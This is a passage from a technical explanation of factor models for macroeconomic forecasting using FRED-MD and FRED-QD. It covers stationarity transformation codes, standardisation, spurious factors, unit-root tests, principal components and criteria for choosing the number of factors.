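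Closely related series can need different treatment. In the interest rate group, the nine interest rates have code 2 because they can drift for years. The eight spreads have code 1, because two rates that drift together can have a stable difference. The other code 1 series are two measures of weekly hours and the VIX.

All the series that remain from McCracken and Ng's 2015 list, including those with replacement sources, still have their original codes. The number of series with each code has changed only because series have been added or removed. The biggest change was the removal of the seven ISM series, which were among the 18 series that had code 1 at the time.

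The assigned codes aren't necessarily right, and McCracken and Ng don't always treat a series the same way in their two databases. Housing starts are in log levels (code 4) in FRED-MD, but McCracken and Ng report that no series in FRED-QD has that code.

Only 21 of the 126 series enter the panel without differencing, so the transformed data and the factors estimated from them consist mostly of monthly changes. This makes the factors a poor guide to the state of the business cycle unless they are summed over time. McCracken and Ng used a standard algorithm to find turning points and compared the results with the official US recession dates. The first factor agreed with the recession dates only 65% of the time, but its running total matched all of them. The running total did less well for expansions, with 67% classified correctly.

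### Putting the series on a common scale

After these transformations the series are still in different units. Industrial production growth is a number like 0.005, the VIX is a number like 20, and the log of housing starts is about 7. Researchers therefore standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

zₜ = (xₜ − mean of x) / standard deviation of x

Standardizing gives every series a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the choice of units no longer matters. For example, counting housing starts in single homes rather than thousands adds 6.9 to every log value, and subtracting the mean removes this constant.

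Standardisation matters because principal components analysis finds the weighted average that captures the most variance, and a series with large numbers has a large variance. Suppose two series have a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 10 and 1. Without standardisation, the first principal component gives them weights of 0.999 and 0.050, so it is almost a copy of the first series. It captures 99% of the total variance, but only because of the difference in scale. After standardisation, the weights are equal and the component captures 75%.

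In FRED-MD the differences in scale are much larger. If the VIX has a standard deviation of 8 points and industrial production growth has one of 0.01, the variance of the VIX is 640,000 times as large, and the first factor would be little more than the VIX. Expressing growth in per cent would cut the ratio to 64, so the estimated factor would depend on the choice of units.

Standardisation also makes the share of variance that a factor explains easier to interpret. Each series has a variance of 1, so the total variance of 134 series is 134. The first factor's share of 15.9% equals the variance of about 21 series.

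The drawback of standardisation is that a series that is mostly measurement error after two differences gets the same variance as total employment growth. In the 2015 panel, McCracken and Ng found 22 series for which the idiosyncratic component made up about 90% of the variance or more. They named eleven of the worst cases, and nine of these had code 6, compared with only a quarter of the whole panel. Double differencing may partly explain this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the overall CPI also had code 6 and a single factor explained 68% of its variance.

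A few extreme values can also distort the scale of a series. The code 7 values around 2008 alone give nonborrowed reserves a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points over the whole sample since 1959. After standardisation, the February 2008 value is more than 20 standard deviations from the mean, and a change of 10 percentage points, which would have been large in 2007, is only 0.2 standard deviations. McCracken and Ng therefore check the transformed series for outliers before estimating factors.

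## Deciding which series are stationary and how the choice affects forecasts

A forecaster who applies the t-codes accepts McCracken and Ng's judgement of how many times to difference each series. If they chose too few differences, the panel keeps trends that can produce spurious factors, and if they chose too many, it loses the slow movements that matter most for a forecast of the coming year.

### Factors that do not exist

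Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, worked out what happens when a researcher leaves trending data undifferenced. Take a large panel of random walks, which are series that start each month where they ended the last one and add an unpredictable shock. If the shocks are unrelated across series, the panel has no factors. Yet as the panel grows, the share of its variance that the kth principal component captures approaches

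6/(π²k²)

This is about 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third, so the first three appear to explain 83% of the variance in a panel of unrelated series.

This happens because a random walk can stay far above or below its average for years, so most of its variance comes from slow swings. Over a fixed sample, a few smooth waves can approximate most of these swings. The first is half a cosine wave, which goes from high at one end of the sample to low at the other, and the second is a full wave. Every random walk contains some positive or negative amount of each wave, so the principal components pick up these waves, which look like long economic cycles on a chart.

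The usual checks don't help. Onatski and Wang show that standard criteria for the number of factors also select a few factors. Tests often suggest that what remains of each series after removing the "factors" is stationary, as if the factors had accounted for the trends.

The formula applies to series that have not been divided by their standard deviations. Standardising reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, simulated the standardised case with 100 unrelated series, half of them random walks and half pure noise. With 600 months of data, the first three components captured 22%, 9% and 5% of the total variance. Nearly all of that must come from the random walks, so the three components explain roughly three quarters of the random walks' variance.

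Harald Uhlig encountered the problem in 2009, before there was a theory to explain it. While discussing a study that had extracted factors from 245 quarterly macroeconomic series, he simulated unrelated series that were about as persistent as the real ones. The factors from the simulated series explained a share of the variance so close to that explained by the real factors that he first suspected a mistake in his code.

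Spurious factors can arise even when the series aren't exact random walks. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) studies series that each return to their mean, but very slowly. In one example, for a sample of 600 months, between 98.3% and 100% of a deviation would survive from one month to the next, depending on the series. The first spurious factor still captures 38% of the variance. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn that spurious relationships can arise even if persistence is mild and affects only a small part of a large panel. They argue that differencing before principal components analysis may be suitable even for stationary data.

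A strong factor in undifferenced data can also be real. Hamilton and colleagues simulated a panel in which half the series shared one random-walk trend, and principal components of the levels correctly indicated a single factor in every sample. The size of a factor in levels therefore doesn't show whether it is real. Onatski and Wang advise researchers to always compare an analysis in levels with one in differences.

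### What too much differencing removes

If undifferenced trends were the only danger, forecasters could difference everything. But differencing shrinks slow movements as well as magnifying noise. A regular cycle that lasts P months comes out of one round of differencing with its size multiplied by 2 sin(π/P), and a second round multiplies it by the same number again:

| Length of cycle | Original size | After one difference | After two differences |
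|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 12 months | 1 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 60 months | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Suppose a series contains a five-year business cycle and an equally large two-month zigzag from measurement error. Differencing once makes the zigzag 19 times as large as the cycle, and differencing twice makes it 365 times as large. One difference is still worthwhile for a series with a strong trend. If the series was already stationary, differencing increases the noise relative to the cycle with no benefit, which economists call over-differencing.

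Keeping only the latest difference of a stationary series can discard nearly all of the information useful for a forecast. Suppose a stationary series closes 5% of the gap to its mean each month, and the aim is to predict its change over the next twelve months. The current level explains 23% of the variance of that change, because a series far above its mean will probably fall. The latest monthly change explains only 0.6%.

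### Why a test often cannot settle the question

Economists use unit-root tests to decide whether a series needs differencing. The simplest version starts from a series that depends on its own previous value:

yₜ = a + ρyₜ₋₁ + shock

If ρ is below one, the effects of a shock fade and the series is stationary. If ρ equals one, the series has a unit root, and the effects of a shock never fade. Subtracting yₜ₋₁ from both sides gives

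yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = a + (ρ − 1)yₜ₋₁ + shock

The Dickey–Fuller test estimates this second equation by least squares. With a unit root, the level of the series doesn't help predict its next change, so the coefficient on yₜ₋₁ is zero. In a stationary series the coefficient is negative, because high values tend to precede falls. The economist divides the estimate by its standard error and rejects the unit root if the result is below a threshold. In large samples the 5% threshold is about −2.86 rather than the usual −1.65, because the ratio doesn't follow a normal distribution when there is a unit root. Practical versions of the test add lagged changes to the equation to allow for short-run patterns.

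The test starts by assuming a unit root and needs strong evidence to abandon it. When ρ is close to one, even long samples often don't supply that evidence. As a rough guide, the typical ratio for a stationary series is

−√(T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

With 600 months of data and a ρ of 0.95, the test statistic is typically about −3.9, so the test will usually detect that the series is stationary. With a ρ of 0.99, the statistic is only about −1.7, so the test has low power and will usually miss it. Reaching the critical value of −2.86 would then take about 1,600 months of data, or more than 130 years.

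Many macroeconomic series fall in this range. Onatski and Wang report that a standard unit-root test at the 5% level could not reject a unit root for about half of the 245 series in the study that Uhlig discussed. About a third of those cases were marginal, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.15. These results do not prove that half of the series are I(1).

The low power of unit-root tests does little harm to short forecasts. Wrongly assuming that ρ is 1 when it is 0.99 raises the mean squared error of forecasts from the series' own past by only about 0.5% at one month and about 6% at twelve months. Francis Diebold and Lutz Kilian argued from simulations in 2000 that unit-root tests are useful for choosing between forecasting models, even though the tests often can't determine whether a series has a unit root. But they simulated forecasts from a single series. In a factor model, repeating the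 same wrong decision across twenty similar series can change the factors.

### How tests, precedent and judgement enter the codes

For FRED-QD, McCracken and Ng copied most of the official codes from the panel that Stock and Watson had used to study the 2007–09 recession, rather than running one test on every series. For monthly series that were not in that panel, their stated rule was to copy the code from FRED-MD. They call these benchmark codes and suggest reconsidering them because the persistence of many series has changed over the decades.

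They then tested the codes with DF-GLS, a more powerful version of the Dickey–Fuller test. If the test didn't reject a unit root in a series, they differenced the series and tested again until it did. They ran the procedure twice, choosing the number of lagged changes in the test equation once with the Schwarz information criterion (SIC) and once with a modified Akaike information criterion (MAIC).

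Many of the codes matched the inherited ones, but the two rules produced different exceptions. The main change under the SIC was to prices, which mostly needed one difference instead of two. Under the MAIC, the number of series that needed two differences of the log more than doubled, and many of the additions were measures of output and income, including real GDP. If real GDP needed two differences, the economy's growth rate would be I(1), with no normal level to which it returns. In the working-paper version of the article, McCracken and Ng write that this "does not strike us as reasonable", which is partly why they relied on the SIC for their forecasts.

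### Some disputed codes

Housing starts are not the only series that McCracken and Ng treat differently in their two databases:

| Series | FRED-MD | FRED-QD |
|---|---|---|
| Housing starts and building permits | Log level (4) | Change in log (5) |
| Capacity utilisation in manufacturing | Change (2) | Level (1) |
| Help-wanted index | Change (2) | Level (1) |
| Weekly hours in goods production | Level (1) | Change (2) |
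| Weekly hours in manufacturing | Level (1) | Level (1) |
| Weekly overtime in manufacturing | Change (2) | Change (2) |

The difference in frequency can't explain this, because averaging a monthly series over quarters does not change how many times it needs differencing. The codes also don't always follow the stated rule. Regional building permits and hours in goods production were not in Stock and Watson's panel, so FRED-QD should have FRED-MD's codes for them, but it has different ones.

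Housing starts rise and fall sharply over the business cycle but have grown little in the long run, which favours leaving them in log levels. The unit-root tests partly support this, classifying about half of the series in FRED-QD's housing group as stationary without differencing under both lag rules. The slow swings in undifferenced housing data may help show where the economy is in the cycle. But FRED-MD has ten housing series, all very persistent, and such data can strengthen a spurious factor.

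The working week can't grow without limit, which is a good argument for leaving hours in levels. The same argument applies to overtime, which McCracken and Ng difference in both databases. But a bounded series can still drift enough over a few decades to behave like an I(1) series.

Hamilton and colleagues note that interest rates have trended strongly downward since 1980, and ask whether an economist should treat them as stationary, difference them or subtract a time trend. FRED-MD differences interest rates but leaves the spreads between them in levels. This is consistent if the rates are cointegrated, meaning that they share a trend that cancels in the spread. Leaving spreads in levels also preserves some information that differencing would remove, such as whether long-term rates are above short-term ones. Unit root tests don't settle the question, since the median code in FRED-QD's interest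 rate group, which includes both rates and spreads, was 1 (levels) under the SIC and 2 (first differences) under the MAIC.

The dispute over whether log prices are I(1) or I(2) affects the most series. If the log of a price index is I(2), inflation is I(1), and a rise in inflation has a permanent effect. That is plausible for the 1970s, when inflation rose for years, but less so for the decades after 1990, when it usually returned to about 2%. FRED-MD's codes treat every price series as I(2). The SIC tests on FRED-QD favoured I(1) for most prices, while the MAIC tests favoured I(2).

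### What happens to the factors and the forecasts

McCracken and Ng estimated factors from FRED-QD with all three sets of codes:

| Codes | Variance explained by first factor | By second factor | By first four together | Correlation of first factor with the one from inherited codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 20% | 8% | 40% | 1 |
| Test-based, SIC | 17% | 15% | 44% | 0.95 |
| Test-based, MAIC | 13% | 9% | 33% | 0.56 |

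The first factor tracks employment and output in every case. It is much weaker with the MAIC codes, probably because the second difference removed much of the business cycle from the output series. With the SIC codes, consumer prices became the second factor instead of the third, and its share of the variance rose from 7% to 15%. That could mean that double differencing had hidden a real common movement in inflation. It could also partly reflect the persistence of inflation, since slow-moving series tend to produce large components whether or not they are related. Both explanations fit the larger share of variance, so the forecasts matter more.

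For the forecasting test, McCracken and Ng predicted eight quarterly series one and four quarters ahead, from 1985 to 2018. They compared the inherited codes with SIC codes, which they re-estimated at each date from about the latest 27 years of data. For each set of codes they estimated seven factors and tried all 127 possible combinations of them, each alongside four lags of the target. The benchmark was an autoregression with four lags and the inherited codes. These are the lowest RMSFE ratios four quarters ahead:

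| Target | Best model with inherited codes | Best model with test-based codes |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Industrial production | 0.88 | 0.92 or more |
| Unemployment rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Consumer price index | 0.93 or more | 0.90 |
| Consumption prices | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GDP price index | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Producer price index | 0.77 or more | 0.77 |

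Where the table gives a lower limit, none of the ten best models used those codes. At the one-quarter horizon, all ten best models for each of the four real and financial targets used the inherited codes. Over both horizons, 64 of the 80 best models for those targets used them, compared with only 19 of 80 for prices.

The most striking result is for producer prices, where the best models reduced the root mean squared error over four quarters from the benchmark's 6.9 percentage points to about 5.3. The factors account for little of this improvement, since the ten best models used very different combinations of them and all had an error 0.77 times the benchmark's. McCracken and Ng also count 128 models with test-based codes that significantly beat the benchmark. Only 127 of those models contain factors, so the other must be the plain autoregression with test-based codes.

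The test-based codes probably helped by changing how the models treated the target. If a model treats a price index as I(2), its forecast for the coming year starts by assuming that the latest quarter's inflation will continue. Suppose an oil shock raises producer prices by 3% in one quarter. The I(2) forecast starts from a rise of about 12% over the next four quarters, and the regression has to correct it using only past changes in inflation. The I(1) forecast starts from the current price level and adds the growth that the regression predicts, which works better for a series whose jumps in quarterly growth seldom persist.

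McCracken and Ng changed the codes of the target and the panel together, so their experiment doesn't measure how much each contributed. They also report only the best of many models, which makes the ratios against the benchmark look better than a forecaster could have expected in advance. A procedure that eliminates models significantly worse than the best one eliminated none of the 256 models for producer prices. The evidence supports treating price indices as I(1) when they are the target, at least a year ahead. McCracken and Ng cite two 2019 studies, one using random forests, that also forecast inflation better by treating it as stationary. The inherited codes did well for real activity, and there is little reason to replace them with the results of automatic tests.

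### Transformations that avoid the choice

A forecaster can use both levels and differences. An ordinary regression gives identical forecasts whether it uses this month's and last month's levels or this month's level and the change since last month, because both pairs contain the same information. This equivalence fails for principal components, which depend on the variance of each series, and for methods that shrink coefficients towards zero. *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2021) tested such choices with a range of machine learning methods and found that adding moving averages of the data could bring important gains for various targets, and that the standard factors were almost always worth including. A moving average of twelve monthly changes equals the change over the year divided by twelve, so it restores some of the slow movements that monthly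 differencing suppresses.

In a paper first circulated in 2022 and revised in August 2026, Hamilton and colleagues propose applying the same transformation to every series. They object to the sharp distinction the codes make between stationary and nonstationary series. A stationary series with a ρ of 0.99 looks almost the same as a random walk, but the usual procedure leaves the first in levels and differences the second, after which they look nothing alike.

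Their method has three steps:

1. Regress each series on a constant and the twelve monthly values that were available two years earlier.
2. Keep the residual, which is the part of today's value that the series' own past did not predict two years ago.
3. Standardise the residuals and compute their principal components.

The regression adapts to each series without a prior test. For a random walk, the best two-year forecast is the value two years ago, so the residual is approximately the change over 24 months. If a series is almost impossible to predict two years ahead, the residual is close to the original series minus its mean. Least squares removes any trend because a trend left in the residuals would make the squared errors very large.

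The main drawback is that two-year forecast errors overlap, which makes them persistent and can bring back spurious factors in short samples. Hamilton and colleagues measured this with their 100 unrelated series. The table shows how often a standard criterion correctly found no factors:

| Months of data | Raw levels | Two-year forecast errors | One-year forecast errors | One-month forecast errors |
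|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 400 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 600 | 0% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| 800 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They conclude that the two-year version works reasonably well with 50 years of data, and they suggest one-year or one-month errors for shorter samples. FRED-MD is long enough for the two-year version, but a 20-year estimation window would be too short for it. One-month errors do best in the simulation, but they are more sensitive to extreme months such as those of 2020, while a two-year error averages out some of the shock.

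Hamilton and colleagues applied the method to the 2015 version of FRED-MD. With the official codes, unemployment enters as a jagged series of monthly changes, while the purchasing managers' index enters in levels. With their method, industrial production, unemployment and the purchasing managers' index all show the same business cycle. Their first principal component is also much smoother than the one from the official codes, which McCracken and Ng had to sum over time to date recessions.

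With this method, the researcher still has to judge which series to put in logs, and nonborrowed reserves needed special treatment. Hamilton and colleagues have proved that the estimated factors converge to the true ones for panels of stationary and I(1) series. The proof allows for a few I(2) series but not for a number that grows with the panel, though they expect the result to hold more generally. This limit matters for FRED-MD because a quarter of its series are I(2) if the official codes are right. A smoother factor helps describe the business cycle, but it doesn't necessarily forecast better.

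### Hindsight in fixed codes

The codes also affect the fairness of forecast tests. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) describes two ways in which later information can leak into a test: a pretrained model may have been trained on the outcomes, and revised data differ from the figures first published. Choosing codes using the full sample is a third way. McCracken and Ng published FRED-MD's codes in 2015, so a test that starts with the August 1999 vintage and uses those codes relies on decisions made up to 16 years later, even if every figure in the vintage was available at the time.

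The effect is probably small for industrial production, which any forecaster in 1999 would have put in log differences. It could be larger for prices, since the case for treating inflation as stationary strengthened as years of stable inflation accumulated. Someone who switches all the price series to code 5 today and reruns a test from the 1980s is using knowledge that forecasters did not have then. McCracken and Ng avoided this in their FRED-QD experiment by choosing the test-based codes again at each date from past data, but they still used revised data.

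## Extracting factors with principal components and choosing how many

Once the series are stationary and standardised, the forecaster has a table of values zᵢₜ, where i is the series and t the month. Each value is a loading times the factor, plus an idiosyncratic component. The forecaster can't observe the factor, so can't estimate the loadings by an ordinary regression of each series on it. Principal components analysis estimates the factor and the loadings together. In its basic form it needs a complete table, so we assume for now that no values are missing.

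### The least-squares problem

With one factor, the aim is to choose all the loadings λᵢ and all the factor values Fₜ so that the average squared residual is as small as possible:

V = (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ (zᵢₜ − λᵢFₜ)²

A panel of 126 series and 800 months has 100,800 values, and the model fits them with 126 loadings and 800 factor values.

One way to solve the problem is to alternate between two sets of regressions. The first set starts from a rough guess at the factor, such as the average of all the series, and regresses each series on it to get the loadings. The second set holds the loadings fixed and, for each month, regresses that month's 126 values on the 126 loadings to get a better value of Fₜ. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. *A Data-Adaptive Factor Model Using Composite Quantile Approach* (Park and Oh, 2025) alternates in this way to fit a model of quantiles instead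 of averages. When the goal is to minimize squared residuals, a shortcut can replace the alternation.

Scale the factor to have a variance of one. The best loading for a series is then its correlation with the factor, and the residual variance of that series is 1 − λᵢ². To minimise the average residual, we therefore need the factor whose squared correlations with the N series have the largest sum. This factor must be a weighted sum of the series, because any part of it unrelated to them would take up some of its variance and explain nothing. If w is the list of weights and R is the N × N matrix of correlations between the series, the sum of squared correlations is

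w′R²w / w′Rw

This is largest when w solves

Rw = μw

with the largest possible μ. A solution w is called an eigenvector of R, and μ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying an eigenvector by R changes its size by a factor of μ but leaves the proportions between the weights unchanged. At the solution, the sum of squared correlations equals μ, so the factor explains a share μ/N of the panel's variance.

Each additional factor uses the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue. The factor is the weighted sum of the series that explains the most remaining variance, and it is uncorrelated with the earlier factors. The N eigenvalues sum to N, the total variance of the standardised panel.

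### An example with three series

Suppose a panel has three series and every pair has a correlation of 0.6:

| | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Series 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Series 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Multiplying the correlation matrix by equal weights of 1, 1 and 1 gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 in each row, so equal weights are an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 2.2. The other two eigenvalues are 0.4 each. The first factor explains 2.2/3, or 73%, of the variance, and each series has a correlation of √0.73 = 0.86 with it.

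In a month when the three series stand at 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, their sum is 3.0. The sum has a variance of 6.6 over the whole sample, so dividing by √6.6 gives a factor value of 1.17. Multiplying this by the loading of 0.86 gives every series a fitted value of 1.0, the average of the three that month. The residuals are 0, −0.5 and 0.5.

The 73% is too high as an estimate of what the series have in common. If a single true factor produced these correlations, with equal loadings and unrelated idiosyncratic components, it would account for 60% of the variance. The estimated factor explains more because it contains a third of each series' own noise. This problem fades as the panel grows:

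| Number of series | Variance explained by first component | Correlation of estimated factor with true factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 64% | 0.97 |
| 126 | 60% | 0.997 |

In the three-series panel, the other two components each explain 13% of the variance, although by assumption they are pure noise. An extra component always explains some variance, so choosing the number of factors is difficult.

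### Scale, sign and rotation

The data determine only the product of the loadings and the factors. Doubling a factor and halving its loadings leaves the fit unchanged, so researchers set the scale by convention. Many set the variance of each factor to one, while McCracken and Ng set the average squared loading on each factor to one. The sign is also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of a factor and its loadings turns a factor that rises in booms into one that rises in recessions, with the same fit.

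With two or more factors, we can also mix them. Suppose F₁ and F₂ fit a panel, and define

G₁ = (F₁ + F₂)/√2 and G₂ = (F₁ − F₂)/√2

Two factors f₁ and f₂ can be replaced with (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. A series with loadings λ₁ and λ₂ on the original factors then has loadings (λ₁ + λ₂)/√2 and (λ₁ − λ₂)/√2 on the new ones, and its fitted value is the same every month. Economists call this a rotation. Kim and Lee (2026) state the general rule in *Bayesian Estimation of the Eigenstructure in High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models*. If the loadings are B and the factors f, then for any rotation matrix Q the loadings BQ and the factors Q′f describe the data equally well.

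Principal components analysis chooses factors that are uncorrelated and that each explain as much of the remaining variance as possible. This is a statistical convention, so the factors need not correspond to individual economic shocks. If the economy has a demand shock and a supply shock, the first component is usually a mixture of both.

Rotating the factors does not change a forecast that uses all of them, because least squares adjusts the coefficients to compensate. Rotation matters when the forecaster keeps only some of the factors or wants to name them. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026), which has seven factors, avoids this problem by tying factors to specific observable series that represent growth, prices and financial conditions. *A Korean Macroeconomic Database for Data-Rich Policy Analysis and U.S.--Korea Dependence* (2025) fixes the signs of its first two factors with an interest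 rate spread and manufacturing output.

A forecaster who re-estimates the factors every month has to check that their signs have not flipped since the last estimate. McCracken and Ng did this by requiring the first factor to be positive in January 1961. In their FRED-MD estimates from 1970 onward, they never had to reverse its sign.

### When the estimates converge

Stock and Watson proved in 2002 that the estimated factors converge to the true factors only up to a rotation, and that this holds even if the factor model changes somewhat over time. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, showed that the average squared error of the estimated factors shrinks in proportion to 1/N or 1/T, whichever is larger, where N is the number of series and T is the number of months. For a panel of 126 series and 800 months, 1/N is larger, so adding informative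 series would improve the estimates more than adding another decade of data.

The main conditions are that the factors are strong and the idiosyncratic components are nearly unrelated. In terms of eigenvalues, each factor's eigenvalue must rise in proportion to the number of series as the panel grows, while the idiosyncratic eigenvalues stay bounded. In the equal-correlation example, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 0.6(N − 1) and all the others are 0.4. The first rises by 0.6 with every new series while the others stay the same, so the gap is easy to see in a large enough panel.

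Dijk and Cho (2026), in *Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional time series*, checked this on 108 FRED-MD series. They drew random subsets of 5 to 108 series, 100 for each size, and computed each subset's largest eigenvalue. It grew roughly linearly with subset size, which is good evidence for at least one strong factor but doesn't show whether a fifth or an eighth factor is also strong.

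*Approximate Quantile Factor Models* (2026) finds that the idiosyncratic components in FRED-MD and FRED-QD are correlated both over time and across series, which violates the stricter assumption of complete independence. Standard proofs allow some correlation, but they also assume that extreme values are not too frequent, which is questionable for a panel that includes 2020.

### The price of one more factor

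The average squared residual V(k) always falls when the number of factors k rises. Bai and Ng's criteria add a penalty for each factor, and the researcher picks the k with the lowest total. McCracken and Ng used the version called PCp2:

PCp2(k) = V(k) + k × σ² × (N + T)/(NT) × log(min(N, T))

Here log is the natural logarithm and σ² is an estimate of the idiosyncratic variance, usually the average squared residual at the largest number of factors considered. The penalty depends on both N and T because the factors are estimated from both dimensions of the panel. It shrinks as the panel grows, but slowly enough to prevent noise from being counted as a factor.

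McCracken and Ng's first study of FRED-MD had 134 series and 658 months. Their eight factors explained 0.476 of the variance, leaving 0.524. Taking that as σ², the calculation is

(134 + 658)/(134 × 658) = 0.00898

0.00898 × log 134 = 0.0440

0.0440 × 0.524 = 0.023

A factor therefore has to explain at least 2.3% of the panel's total variance to be included. The eighth explained 2.4%, so it barely qualified. Small changes in method could alter the number of factors. When McCracken and Ng left extreme values in the data, they got nine. A related penalty, log(min(N, T))/min(N, T), would lower the threshold to 1.9%. A smaller σ² would also lower it. If the researcher allowed up to 20 factors and these left 35% of the variance unexplained, the threshold would be 1.5%.

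It helps to compare these figures with what pure noise would produce. Dunson (2026), in *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series*, uses a standard result for independent series, whose largest eigenvalue should be about

(1 + √(N/T))²

For 134 series and 658 months, the formula gives 2.1, or 1.6% of the variance. The eighth factor's eigenvalue is about 3.2, so it is probably more than noise. But the margin is smaller than it looks, because the formula also assumes no correlation from month to month, and persistence raises the eigenvalues of unrelated series.

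The threshold is much higher in a short sample. McCracken and Ng repeated the selection for every month from 1970, using only the data up to that month. The number of factors rose from two in early 1970 to six in early 1980, and moved between seven and eight towards the end of the sample. Much of the increase may reflect the longer sample rather than a more complicated economy. With 130 series, 119 months and three quarters of the variance unexplained, the threshold in early 1970 would have been 5.8%, so a factor had to be more than twice as strong to count as in the full sample.

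The same arithmetic is a problem for forecasts from rolling windows, which use only the most recent years. Park and Oh chose the number of factors from 20 years of data and used that number for every ten-year window in their forecasting test. With 127 series, 120 months and the same σ² of 0.524, the threshold would be 4.1%. Only four of McCracken and Ng's eight factors clearly exceed that. Choosing the number from the full sample also gives the forecaster some information from the future.

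### Ratios, gaps and shuffled data

Other methods look for a break in the sequence of eigenvalues. Seung Ahn and Alex Horenstein's 2013 eigenvalue-ratio criterion divides each eigenvalue by the next and chooses the number of factors at which this ratio is largest, with no need for a penalty. In McCracken and Ng's results, the first factor explains 2.3 times as much variance as the second, and none of the next six ratios is above 1.3. The criterion would therefore choose a single factor, unless the variance explained fell by more than half from the eighth factor to the ninth.

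*Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues* (Onatski, 2010) uses differences between adjacent eigenvalues instead of ratios. Onatski proved that the largest eigenvalues due to idiosyncratic components cluster around a single point, while those due to factors grow without limit. The gaps between adjacent idiosyncratic eigenvalues should therefore be small, so the number of factors is the position of the last large gap. The method works well even when the idiosyncratic components are substantially correlated, which is an advantage with macroeconomic data.

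These methods can disagree widely on the same panel. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) used four factors, the number given by Bai and Ng's criterion and two others, although the eigenvalue ratio and an earlier test by Onatski gave one. It argued that the ratio can perform poorly when one factor is much stronger than the rest, and that Onatski's earlier test can do so when the sample is short relative to the number of series. The first objection also applies to FRED-MD, where a dominant first factor produces the largest ratio whether or not there are other real factors. The ratio can be very stable when the factors are more similar in strength. For the Korean panel, it gave four factors whether the researchers allowed a maximum of 8 or 30.

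Parallel analysis, a method from psychology, estimates the noise level from the data. The researcher shuffles the months of each series separately, which destroys any relation between the series, then computes the eigenvalues again and keeps the factors whose original eigenvalues are larger than those the shuffled data usually produce. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) proposes a rank-based version that is less sensitive to extreme values. In one simulation with 12 weak factors and many extreme values, the rank-based version found the right number every time, ordinary parallel analysis did so in 10–15% of trials, and Bai and Ng's criteria never did.

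Shuffling economic data also destroys each series' correlation with its own past. The noise level may then be too low, as with the formula for independent series, and the method may count too many factors.

### How many factors recent studies find

Two more studies from 2025 estimate the number of factors in FRED-MD. *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) uses Bai and Ng's IC2, which has the same penalty as PCp2 but applies it to the logarithm of V(k), so it needs no estimate of σ². *Weak Factor Analysis via Temporally Weighted PCA* (2025) uses a ratio method. The table also shows results from the sources already discussed:

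| Source | Panel | Method | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCracken and Ng | 134 series, 1960–2014 | PCp2 | 8 |
| Park and Oh | 127 series, 2000–2019 | Bai and Ng | 8 |
| *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* | 126 series | IC2 | 7 |
| Dijk and Cho | 108 series, 1960–2023 | Three Bai and Ng criteria | 7 with each |
| *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* | 116 series, mostly from FRED-MD, 1973–2023 | Balance of fit and computing cost | 7 |
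| *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* | 116 series, 1959–2025 | Parallel analysis, ordinary and rank-based | 7 with each |
| Same | Same | Adjusted eigenvalues | 5 |
| Same | Same | Three Bai and Ng criteria | 20 with each, the maximum allowed |
| *Weak Factor Analysis via Temporally Weighted PCA* | 121 series, 777 months | Ratio | 1 |

The studies usually select seven or eight factors, but their results are not independent, since the panels overlap heavily and several studies use the same family of criteria. The result of 20 factors is hard to reconcile with Dijk and Cho's seven, which came from the same three criteria on a similar panel, though different treatment of trends or extreme months could explain the difference. Twenty was also the maximum allowed, and a result at the maximum does not establish the number of factors, since a maximum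 of 30 might well have given 30. The single factor in the last row is also weak evidence, because the study appears to have computed it before applying the transformation codes, and a shared trend in the raw levels could then dominate everything else.

Changes in the loadings can also inflate the estimated number of factors. Suppose one true factor drives the panel throughout, but many series respond to it differently after 1984. A model with fixed loadings then needs two factors, one active before 1984 and one active afterwards. *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* shows that with m such breaks, r true factors can look like (m + 1) × r factors. In its simulations, two true factors with three breaks appear as eight. Some of the seven or eight factors found in six decades of US data may therefore be the same factor with different loadings.

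### What the eight factors measure

To interpret the factors, McCracken and Ng regressed each series on the first factor, then on the first two, and so on. The increase in R², the share of variance explained, measures what each new factor adds for that series. Averaged over all 134 series, it gives the factor's share of the panel's variance:

| Factor | Share of variance | Series it explains best, with the R² it adds | Interpretation |
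|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | Employment in goods production (0.75), total non-farm employment (0.73) | Real activity |
| 2 | 0.069 | Ten-year Treasury spread (0.61), Aaa corporate bond spread (0.61) | Interest rate spreads |
| 3 | 0.066 | Consumer prices of commodities (0.73), overall CPI (0.68) | Prices |
| 4 | 0.051 | Aaa corporate bond yield (0.38), housing starts (0.27) | Interest rates and housing |
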